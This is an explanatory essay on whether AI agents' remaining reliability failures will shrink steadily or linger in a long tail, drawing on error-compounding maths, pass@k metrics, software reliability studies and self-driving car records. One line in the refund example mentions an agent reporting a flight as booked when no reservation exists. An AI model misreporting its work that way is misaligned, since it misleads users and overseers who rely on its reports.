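# Whether the reliability gaps of AI agents close smoothly or persist in a long tail

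## What the disagreement is about

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools (a browser, a database, a code editor) to finish a task with little human help. Agents now write software, answer customers and run experiments, and they finish many of these tasks most of the time. The people who build and study them disagree about how quickly the remaining failures will go away. Some expect years of work on increasingly rare mistakes, as happened with self-driving cars. Others expect large-scale training to remove most of the mistakes quickly.

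### One refund, many refunds

When a customer wants to return a water bottle to a shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds, the agent has to confirm who the customer is, find the order, read the returns policy, decide whether it allows this refund, pay the right amount back to the right card and send a confirmation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test for a similar case. Among other things, the test checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, processed the refund and resolved the ticket. The final state matters more than the agent's closing message, because a booking agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

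Reliability is how dependably an agent does a given kind of task correctly, across repeated runs and ordinary changes in conditions (a reworded request, a ruder customer, a slow database). Narayanan (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, splits it into four parts that an average success rate does not separate: whether the agent behaves the same way from run to run, whether it withstands small disturbances, whether its failures are predictable, and how bad they get.

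Engineers count reliability in nines. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If a shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, one nine means 100 botched refunds, two nines mean 10, and three nines mean one. Moving from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten of the remaining failures, even though the change looks tiny on a chart of success rates.

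The failures that remain may have little in common. An agent might fail with a customer who paid with two cards, one who moved house between ordering and returning, or one who wants to exchange an item the shop no longer sells. A long tail is a large number of failure types like these, each rare, that together make up much of the remaining failure rate.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* independent steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing the task correctly is $p^n$. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. When errors are rare, the task's failure rate is roughly *n* times the failure rate of a step, so making a task ten times longer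 raises its failure rate about tenfold, which is a loss of about one nine of reliability.

One bad step can ruin a whole task. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes a language model playing simulated hands of blackjack. If the model miscounted the player's total on the third card, every later decision used the wrong total, and the hand was worthless even if the rest of the logic was sound.

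The formula $p^n$ is still a simplification, and real agents succeed more or less often than it predicts. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it. Mistakes also cluster (one confusing request produces five), which leaves more runs free of errors than the formula predicts. However, a few steps that are much harder than average lower the success rate below the prediction.

Repeated attempts need their own measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for a benchmark in which a language model plays a shop's or an airline's customer, and a program compares the database at the end with the one correct result. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c*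 times, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Eight successes in ten runs, for instance, give a pass^2 of 62% and a pass@2 of 98%.

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 61% on single attempts at the shop tasks and about 25% on pass^8, which requires all eight attempts at a task to succeed. The scores are long out of date, but the relation between them is still informative. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the pass^8 score would have been about 2%. The actual score was more than ten times that, so the model must have succeeded at some tasks nearly every time and at others hardly ever. Its failures were due partly to chance and partly to the task, and retrying only helps with failures due to chance.

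Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" because almost any agent looks good at some fairly small *k*, whereas people who need every step to work are exponentially unforgiving. He makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no human waiting, where extra attempts are an easy way to raise the chance of success. Refunds mostly don't fit this exception, because the shop can't pay a customer eight times and keep only the best attempt.

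### The two positions

The best-known statement of the slow view comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee or intern, and that fixing them would take about a decade. He called the work ahead a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". Karpathy joined Tesla in 2017 and led the computer-vision team behind its Autopilot during his five years there, according to Mint's *Anthropic hires OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy to build next-generation Claude AI models*. In that time, he said, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines".

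Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Karpathy questioned how much of this they really supply. He also argued that serious software shares the risk of severe harm that slowed self-driving down, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions. But he granted that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, which considerably weakens his case for slow progress. His numbers are also rough, since he gave the count of nines from memory and the decade was an intuition averaged over some 15 years in the field. Narayanan's paper supports caution with measurements of 15 models on two benchmarks, finding that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

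On the other side, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that a decade "seems like an eternity". He thought that anyone who put in the work could quickly close many of the gaps, such as trouble with the details of operating a computer, and that Karpathy was wrong to project the past rate of progress forward when progress was speeding up. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had earlier told Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards its attempts that scored well, could deliver "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop", though he said this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. In August 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that AI research itself was "pretty verifiable" and therefore open to steady improvement against a metric. Douglas's and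 Greenblatt's arguments both depend on tasks whose results a program can check, and much of the dispute is about how far they apply to a shop's returns desk, or to most office work.

Then Karpathy partly changed his mind. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". His example was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain-English description (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). Three months earlier, he said, it would have taken him a weekend. He had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to about 80% agent work in December.

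He concedes a good deal here. Four months after he spoke of a decade, coding agents, one important kind of agent, had abruptly become useful to a demanding expert. Anyone who took the October interview as a forecast that they would stay unhelpful into the 2030s was wrong.

It does not tell us how many nines the agents gained, though, because a threshold of usefulness can sit at a very modest success rate. Suppose a job takes a programmer eight hours by hand. Instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes one hour, and a failed attempt costs sixteen more (eight to untangle the mess, eight to do the job properly). Delegating then pays once the agent succeeds more than about 56% of the time. An improvement from 50% to 65% turns agents from a waste of time into a clear saving, and the programmer experiences it as a switch from "doesn't work" to "works", although the agent still fails a third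 of the time and hasn't reached its first nine. The refund desk has different arithmetic. If each automated refund saves $5 of staff time and each uncaught error costs $500, the agent loses money below 99%. (All of these figures are invented. The real threshold depends on who is checking and what a mistake costs.)

Karpathy's caveats fit this reading. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he advised anyone with code that matters to watch the agents "like a hawk". He said simple syntax errors had given way to subtle conceptual ones, in which an agent makes a wrong assumption, doesn't check it, and builds on it. These errors are harder for a reviewer to catch, so each failure may do more harm while the number of failures falls.

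### Shape and speed

Much of the argument mixes up two questions that have separate answers: what shape the decline in failures takes and how fast it happens.

In smooth closure, the failure rate on a fixed mix of tasks falls by a steady factor per year, down to the level users need. If $F_0$ is today's failure rate and *T* is the time that one nine takes, the rate after *t* years is

$$F(t) = F_0 \cdot 10^{-t/T}.$$

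In a persistent tail, either each nine takes longer than the last, so *T* grows, or the failure rate levels off above what users need. The question about shape is whether *T* stays constant, and the question about speed is how large *T* is. The table shows how long four hypothetical agents take to improve from 90% success.

| Path | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 4 months per nine | 4 months | 8 months | 1 year | 1 year 4 months |
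| Steady, 2 years per nine | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 4 months for the first further nine, then three times as long for each next one | 4 months | 1 year 4 months | 4 years 4 months | 13 years 4 months |
| Levels off at 99.5% | 4 months | never | never | never |

Three of the four agents reach 99% reliability on the same day, so fast early progress is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. The slow, steady agent looks worst for years but reaches 99.999% before the third does. Only the first column matters to a company that needs just 99%.

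Karpathy's Tesla estimate works out at roughly 20 to 30 months per nine, close to the second row. If each nine takes the same amount of work, and the amount of work done each year also stays constant, the failure rate falls steadily. The march of nines therefore describes smooth closure, at a pace many users would find painfully slow, although people tend to quote it as an argument for a persistent tail. If the work done each year grows, because companies spend more or because agents take over part of the engineering, the nines arrive faster and faster. So Karpathy could be right about how much work each nine takes even if Mowshowitz is right about how soon the nines will arrive.

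The opposite of smooth closure is that each additional nine of reliability takes more effort than the one before, without limit or until nobody is willing to fund the work. Neither man quite makes this claim. A long tail of failure types might produce this pattern, since each fix would remove a smaller share of the remaining failures. But it need not, if one improvement in a model removes thousands of rare failures together.

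### What hangs on the answer

The important change for jobs comes when people can stop checking the agent's work. At 90% reliability, about 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong, and the shop doesn't know which ones, so somebody has to check them all. The agent saves only the difference in work between doing a refund and checking one. At 99.99%, one refund goes wrong every ten days, and a single person can handle the complaints. Most of the clerks' work disappears between those two points, and how long they have to find other work depends on both the shape and the speed of the improvement in reliability. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy thought in October 2026 that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift" while a small group felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

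Some companies have already loosened supervision. The programmer Thorsten Ball, in *Joy & Curiosity #105*, reports that at Amp, where he works, an agent can ship software to customers, monitor the release, send emails, grant credits and do everything else he can except write to the database. He also describes companies where even a small fix has to wait for someone's approval. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, to make agents the first responders when online services break and have them page a human only for novel problems. Hochstein likens this to automating the control of one complex system with another, which he argues is among the most complex software ever built. The scheme also relies on agents recognising when a problem is novel, which is least certain for rare failures.

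The disagreement also matters for safety. An agent that loses track of its task after a few hours can't carry out a long harmful project on its own, whether someone told it to or it went astray. This protection is a by-product of compounding errors. Smooth closure would erode it at a predictable rate, while a persistent tail would preserve some of it for longer. But even a persistent tail protects less than the $p^n$ formula suggests, because someone who runs a thousand copies of an agent against a thousand targets may need only one to succeed (pass@k), whereas a shop needs every refund to go right (pass^k).

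## Why rare failures are slow to remove: the mathematics

Whether each additional nine of reliability takes longer than the last depends heavily on how many kinds of failure remain and how rare each one is. A simple model assumes that an agent fails the first time it encounters a kind of case and never fails on that kind again. The model is crude, but it explains how two agents with the same success rate today can have very different prospects for improvement.

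### Counting what the agent hasn't met

Suppose 10% of the refunds the shop's agent receives are awkward, and that these fall into types (two cards, a change of address, a discontinued item and so on). Type *i* makes up a share $f_i$ of all refunds. The agent gets each type wrong the first time it comes up, somebody corrects the agent, and it handles that type properly from then on.

After *n* refunds, the chance that type *i* has never come up is $(1-f_i)^n$. The chance that the next refund is of that type is $f_i$. The agent fails on the next refund if both things happen, so its failure rate is the sum over all types:

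$$F(n) = \sum_i f_i\,(1-f_i)^n.$$

We rank the types from most common to rarest and assume that their frequencies follow a power law, $f_i = C\,i^{-a}$, with *a* above 1 so that the frequencies have a finite sum. With *a* = 2, the first type is 100 times as common as the tenth. A smaller *a* means a fatter tail.

After *n* refunds the agent has probably met every type much commoner than one in *n*, and hardly any type much rarer than that. The boundary lies at the rank *k* where $C\,k^{-a} = 1/n$, which gives $k = (Cn)^{1/a}$. The remaining failure rate is roughly the total share of everything beyond the boundary:

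$$F(n) \approx \sum_{i>k} C\,i^{-a} \approx \frac{C\,k^{1-a}}{a-1} \propto n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

To cut its failure rate tenfold, the agent needs $10^{a/(a-1)}$ times as much experience. That is 100 times as much when *a* = 2 and 1,000 times as much when *a* = 1.5.

The failure rate falls exponentially when failures come from a short list of common types. If the awkward 10% consists of 20 types, each making up 0.5% of refunds, the failure rate after $n$ refunds is $0.1 \times 0.995^n$, and each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of refunds, about 460. The table compares the three cases, each starting from 90% success.

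| What makes up the initial 10% of failures | Refunds to reach 99% | To reach 99.9% | To reach 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equally common types | 460 | 920 | 1,380 |
| Endless list, *a* = 2 | 480 | 48,000 | 4.8 million |
| Endless list, *a* = 1.5 | 8,300 | 8.3 million | 8.3 billion |

At 1,000 refunds a day, the agent with the short list reaches 99.99% in a day and a half. The agent with the *a* = 2 tail needs 13 years, even though the two took almost the same time to reach 99%. With *a* = 1.5 it takes about 23,000 years, so this method won't reach 99.99% in practice.

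### From experience to calendar time

The formula measures experience in refunds, but people care about how many years improvement will take. Converting refunds to years depends on how fast experience accumulates, and the conversion can change the shape of the curve as well as its speed.

Take *a* = 2, so that the failure rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If experience grows tenfold every year, the failure rate falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ every year, and the agent gains one nine every two years for as long as the growth lasts. In general, if experience grows by a factor *g* each year, a nine takes

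$$T = \frac{a}{(a-1)\,\log_{10} g}$$

years. Experience that merely doubles each year gives a nine every 6.6 years when *a* = 2.

If experience instead grows by a fixed amount each year, as it does if the shop handles 1,000 refunds every day, the total time has to grow 100-fold for each additional nine of reliability. The next nine therefore takes 99 times as long as all the time before it.

So a long tail of failure types doesn't by itself produce a persistent tail in calendar time. While experience grows exponentially, the reliability gap closes smoothly despite the power law. The persistent tail that the slow side predicts appears once that growth runs out, as it eventually must. For example, a company that pools refund cases from one shop, then ten, then a hundred gains half a nine of reliability at each step, but it eventually runs out of shops. Simulated customers could extend the growth,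 provided that the simulation also produces the rare failure types, which a person or another model has to think of.

### What software engineers measured

Programmers met this problem long before AI agents existed, because a large program contains many faults that each appear only under particular conditions. Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known measurements in 1984. Unusually, he knew how long the software had run as well as how often it had failed, because IBM charged its customers by machine use. More than 60% of the faults he examined in IBM's large system software each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 machine-years. Across 5,000 machines, such a fault still causes about one failure a year.

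In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) summarise his finding that a small share of the faults caused most of the failures in service. This is why early debugging feels productive. It also means that the number of faults repaired is a poor measure of reliability, since the thousandth repair may remove a fault that would not have caused a failure for centuries.

In large systems, the chance that the next test fails declines only as $k/t$, where *t* is the number of tests so far and *k* is a constant. Adams was the first to measure this, and *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, by Brady, Anderson and Ball, sets out to explain it. The probability that a single fault survives testing falls exponentially, but at a different rate for each fault. Common faults disappear first, leaving the rare ones, whose probabilities fall more slowly. Added together, these exponentials look like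 a power law. As a result, a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

If the failure rate declines as $1/t$, each additional nine takes ten times as much testing, compared with 100 times for *a* = 2. The formula approaches this $1/t$ limit as *a* becomes very large. Adams's tables contain some of both patterns, according to Brady and colleagues, whose reading differs from his own. In their reading, the density of faults with failure rate $\varepsilon$ goes as $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ among the more frequent faults and as $\varepsilon^{-1}$ among the rarer ones. A power-law list with exponent *a* has a density of $\varepsilon^{-(1+1/a)}$, so the frequent faults correspond to *a* = 2 and the rare ones to the $1/t$ case. If this reading is right, the testing needed for each additional nine grew by a smaller factor as IBM's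 engineers moved on to the rarer faults.

The $1/t$ decline also has a theoretical justification that requires no assumption about frequencies. A fault with failure rate $\lambda$ survives use for a time *t* with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so it contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the failure rate. That product is largest when $\lambda = 1/t$, where it equals $1/(et)$. A program that started with *N* faults therefore fails at a rate of at most $N/(et)$. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) credits this bound to Bishop and extends it to faults that must cause *d* failures before they are corrected, for which the bound is $Nd/(et)$. An agent that needs five examples of each awkward refund instead of one takes five times as long to reach the same bound, but the bound still falls as $1/t$. This limits the case for slow progress, because a finite list of faults can't keep requiring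 100 times more experience for each extra nine of reliability forever, whatever their frequencies. It can do so for a very long time, though, if *N* runs into the millions.

Later measurements at Siemens agree with the milder tail. In *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, Wagner and Fischer (2016) ranked faults by how often they caused failures and found that each was only 4% to 8% rarer than the one before. At that rate, faults become ten times rarer every 28 to 56 places down the list. Each nine of reliability therefore requires about the same number of repairs as the last, but ten times as much use to expose the faults. Karpathy's claim of constant work per nine can be true of the repairs in such a system, but not of the time spent waiting for faults to appear.

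Not all the software evidence shows a tail. Tandem Computers (1996) tried nine models of reliability growth, and the simple exponential one gave the most stable and accurate predictions. That model corresponds to a few equally common faults. This result is compatible with a long tail, because a test phase lasts months and covers one product, while rare faults take years of use by many customers to appear. An exponential that fits a test phase well may still predict the following decade badly. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* points out that Adams's data set, which supports the tail, is tiny, although it remains one of the few public ones that record use at all.

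### The straight lines of Duane and Crow

Hardware engineers had found a similar pattern twenty years before Adams. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, compared several complex machines under development at General Electric and saw them improve at remarkably similar rates. The machines included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a reliability manual from SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society. Duane divided the number of failures so far by the total test time so far and plotted the result against test time, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line. In symbols, if *N(T)* is the number of failures up to time *T*,

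$$\frac{N(T)}{T} = K\,T^{-s},$$

where *K* is a constant and *s*, the steepness of the line, is the growth rate. A nine takes $10^{1/s}$ times as much testing, so *s* = 1/2 matches the refund agent with *a* = 2. Crow later put the same pattern on a statistical footing. As ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains, his version treats failures as random events whose rate changes over time, which lets engineers attach confidence intervals to the line and test whether it fits.

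These plots can suggest continuing improvement when there is none. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, shows that a brief burst of early failures followed by a constant failure rate can produce much the same decline, and demonstrates this on a set of 56 failures that Crow had analysed. This happens because a cumulative average keeps counting the early failures. A machine that breaks ten times in its first hour and then once every 100 hours has a cumulative rate of about 0.2 failures an hour after 50 hours and about 0.02 after 1,000. The plotted rate falls tenfold between those two points, though the machine is still failing once every 100 hours.

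An agent's average failure rate since launch can keep falling smoothly after its current rate has levelled off. The average can also understate improvement. If a learner makes one mistake and then no more, its average error over *n* trials still falls only as $1/n$. Plotting the failure rate over the latest month avoids both problems, but the line is noisier.

### Memorising and generalising

The arithmetic of the refund agent comes from machine learning. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, wanted to explain why the error of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of training data, often with an exponent below 1/2. Standard theory for models with a limited number of parameters predicts exponents of 1/2 or 1. He therefore studied the simplest learner he could think of, one that stores every example and answers correctly only when an example comes up again. If the frequencies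 follow a power law, its error does too, with exactly the exponent derived above. An exponent below 1/2 means that a nine costs more than 100 times the data, which is a much worse rate than in the IBM or Siemens software. (The error in question is error in predicting text or images, and a botched refund may behave differently.)

In Hutter's model, error falls only as $1/n$ even when the frequencies on the list shrink exponentially, as long as the list never ends. Real lists are finite, and when he ran the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book, its error followed a power law fairly well for a while, then fell faster because the text contains a limited number of different words. He calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning but believes it captures a true reason for the power laws.

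Feldman reached a related conclusion in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He argued that the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, more than errors in the labels. If a case appears once in the training data and resembles nothing else there, a learner can only get it right by memorising it, so a learner that doesn't memorise can't come close to the best achievable error. Neural networks do often memorise individual training examples, even ones that look useless. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and text support the theory, but questions how far the formal results extend to more typical data.

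The argument depends mostly on the assumption that each type of case "resembles nothing else." A competent clerk who has never seen a refund split across two cards will usually work it out. If agents can do the same, they have to meet far fewer types one at a time than the total that exist.

### One improvement, many failures

The case for fast progress is strongest if each new version of the underlying model handles half of the types that the last one failed on, rare and common alike. The failure rate then halves with every version, and each additional nine of reliability takes about 3.3 versions, whatever the list of types looks like. If versions appear at regular intervals, the gap closes smoothly, and the number of refunds the agent has seen no longer matters.

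Steady progress depends on each new version handling the same share of rare failure types as of common ones. If each version instead handles half of the remaining common types but only a tenth of the remaining rare ones, the first few versions bring rapid progress. After that, most of the remaining failures are of rare types, and each additional nine of reliability (a tenfold reduction in the failure rate) takes about 22 versions.

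Improvements may reach into the tail, because many rare cases are combinations of less rare ones. With 100 unusual circumstances there are 4,950 possible pairs, but an agent that can handle a pair once it knows both parts only has to learn the 100 circumstances. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes a similar argument for neural networks, that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

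Error can fall even more sharply when examples share rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) starts from Hutter's model and compares it with data generated by layers of hidden rules. A network that learns one of these rules gets many examples right at once. Its error follows an S-shaped curve, staying nearly flat at first and then falling steeply. Experiments with image-recognition networks confirmed where the drop occurs. The amount of data needed to reach it multiplies with each additional layer of rules. A long flat stretch is therefore poor evidence of whether a failure rate will stay where it is or drop.

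### Fixes that break things

The model also overstates the agent's reliability by assuming that corrections never do damage. In some models of software testing, each repair removes only 0.85 of a fault on average, because repairs sometimes fail or introduce new faults. Brady and colleagues show that the $1/t$ decline still holds under this assumption. They add that automated tests, which developers can rerun after every change, catch most new faults in the parts already tested.

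The damage done by fixes matters more when the failures being fixed are rare. Suppose an average fix breaks something that affects one refund in 100,000. Fixing a type of failure that affects one in 1,000 is worthwhile, but fixing one that affects one in a million makes the agent worse. Once only such rare types remain, the failure rate levels off, however diligent the engineers are. Adams thought, similarly, that once code had been in use for some hundreds of months, the typical IBM customer did better to wait for most defects to cause trouble than to install fixes in advance.

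Agents may be more exposed to this than ordinary programs. A programmer can change one line of code and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining a model can alter its behaviour anywhere. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining as a repair in the engineering sense and call for retesting whatever a change affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. A shop can retest its agent on every refund it has corrected, but not on the kinds it hasn't yet seen, which make up the tail.

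### A world that keeps changing

Finally, the model keeps the list of types fixed. In practice, new types appear as customers make new kinds of difficult requests, the shop changes its returns policy, and the bank updates its software. Lehman (1980), who studied how programs evolve, observed that software doesn't wear out as machines do, but people change it when they find its behaviour wrong, inappropriate or too restricted. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) quotes his argument that this need for continual change is intrinsic to the use of computers.

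A change of environment can also expose failures that were already there. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a debugging team usually makes rapid progress and then reaches diminishing returns, but that important faults often turn up quite quickly when another tester takes over the program. The first team had removed the faults its own tests could reach, but few others. An agent that has become dependable at one shop may likewise show existing faults when it moves to another.

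Suppose the awkward types in the shop with 1,000 refunds a day and *a* = 2 change steadily, each lasting two years before an equally common new one replaces it. The agent then never has more than two years' experience of any type, and often has much less. Its failure rate levels off at about 0.05%, so its reliability is better than three nines but never reaches four. This is a persistent tail in the strict sense, and ordinary turnover produces it even if there is no flaw in how the agent learns.

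The level depends on how much experience the agent gets before conditions change. If 100 such shops sold the same goods under the same rules and pooled their corrections, the rate would settle at about 0.005%. Pooling would not help with types found in only one shop.

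## Self-driving cars: from first demonstrations to driverless service

Engineers have spent forty years trying to turn cars that drive themselves most of the time into cars that do so nearly always. Karpathy takes much of his intuition about agents from this history. It includes a long record of distances between failures and shows how companies began carrying passengers before they had dealt with every rare situation.

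### Longer and longer between failures

Karpathy told Patel about a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. In 1995 a team under the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns sent a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly on motorways. A human took over about every six miles on average, though the longest stretch without help was nearly 100 miles. The same year a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, all but about 50 miles, while its makers worked the pedals.

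DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then organised races. In 2004 the best vehicle travelled about seven miles of a desert course before getting stuck. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in 2005, and six finished a course through a mock town with traffic in 2007. Google hired several of the leading competitors and started its own project in 2009. Around 2014 Karpathy took a ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars, which he remembers as perfect, and he thought the product was very close. But one perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails on one ride in ten would still give nine in ten first-time riders a perfect ride.

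In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google self-driving car. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of greater Phoenix.

The table gives average distances between failures. A disengagement occurs when a human takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Companies that test in California report their disengagements to the state. The last row comes from Waymo's published crash record.

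| Year | Car and setting | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Dickmanns's Mercedes, mostly on motorways | 6 miles per human intervention |
| 2015 | Google, tests in California | 1,200 miles per disengagement |
| 2020 | Waymo, tests in California | 30,000 miles per disengagement |
| 2021 | Waymo, tests in California | 8,000 miles per disengagement |
| To June 2026 | Waymo, driverless service in five areas | 1.5 million miles per crash with a reported injury |

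The distance grew 200-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about one nine every nine years. It grew 25-fold between 2015 and 2020, or about one nine every three and a half years, so later nines did not appear to take longer than earlier ones. Waymo's figure then fell by almost three quarters in a year, a loss of more than half a nine, because the mix of driving changed as the company stepped up testing on San Francisco's crowded streets.

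These figures are rough because companies decide which takeovers count and which roads the cars drive on. The last row also counts a much rarer event than a takeover, so the increase from 8,000 to 1.5 million miles mostly reflects the change in measure.

A single rare event can do a company severe damage. Investors had valued Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, at $30 billion. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit that month, and General Motors gave up on the service in December 2024.

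Industry leaders predicted much faster progress. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. It took eight years, and the service was then available only in part of one metropolitan area. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

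Musk's more recent dates have slipped too. In mid-2025 he said the robotaxi service would reach half the US population by the end of that year, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). In January 2026 Tesla promised to launch in seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June, and by then it had launched in three of them. Musk had also promised owners that their own cars would drive unsupervised in some places by the end of 2025. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that the date is now the second quarter of 2027 and that the promise now covers only neighbourhoods that the robotaxi network serves.

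### The two fleets in 2026

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025), which said a million a week was likely by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. Weekly rides had reached only 500,000 by March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026), which also gives 50,000 for May 2024. Rides therefore grew fivefold in the year to May 2024 and fivefold again in the next eleven months, but only doubled in the eleven months after that. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, a record for the state, though its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

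By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and an estimated 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's rates were 82% and 95% lower, so on these measures it is about 0.75 nines better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes and 1.3 nines better at avoiding serious ones.

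Waymo calculated those figures itself, but outside researchers broadly agree. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). It also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers (Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026)).

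Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with expensive sensors may owe much of its lead to automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, objects that aggregate figures give too little weight to odd cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. These objections cast doubt on how far ahead Waymo is, and some on how its cars would do elsewhere, but they hardly explain away a 95% reduction in serious crashes on the streets where the cars drive.

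The trend is harder to interpret than the level. The reduction in serious crashes was 85% in a study of 56 million miles, then 92% in a later Waymo update, 94% at 220 million miles in the June update from Waymo (2026), and 95% at 271 million. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82% at each of the last three points. These are cumulative averages, so they change slowly even if the newest software performs differently. They also count crashes regardless of fault. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear, and many of those presumably involved another driver hitting the back of a Waymo, which better Waymo software can do little to prevent. The reduction in injury crashes may therefore have stayed at 82% as much because of other drivers as because of Waymo.

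The recalls are better evidence of a tail. A recall of a robotaxi usually means a software update, and Waymo filed several in 2026:

- In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could drive into standing water on faster roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).
- In June it recalled 3,871 after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026)).
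- In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, because cars had again entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo had more trouble with school buses. It recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Unlike the refund agent in the simple model, Waymo's cars can evidently repeat a mistake after a correction, even when the situation is known, the company is well funded and a regulator is watching.

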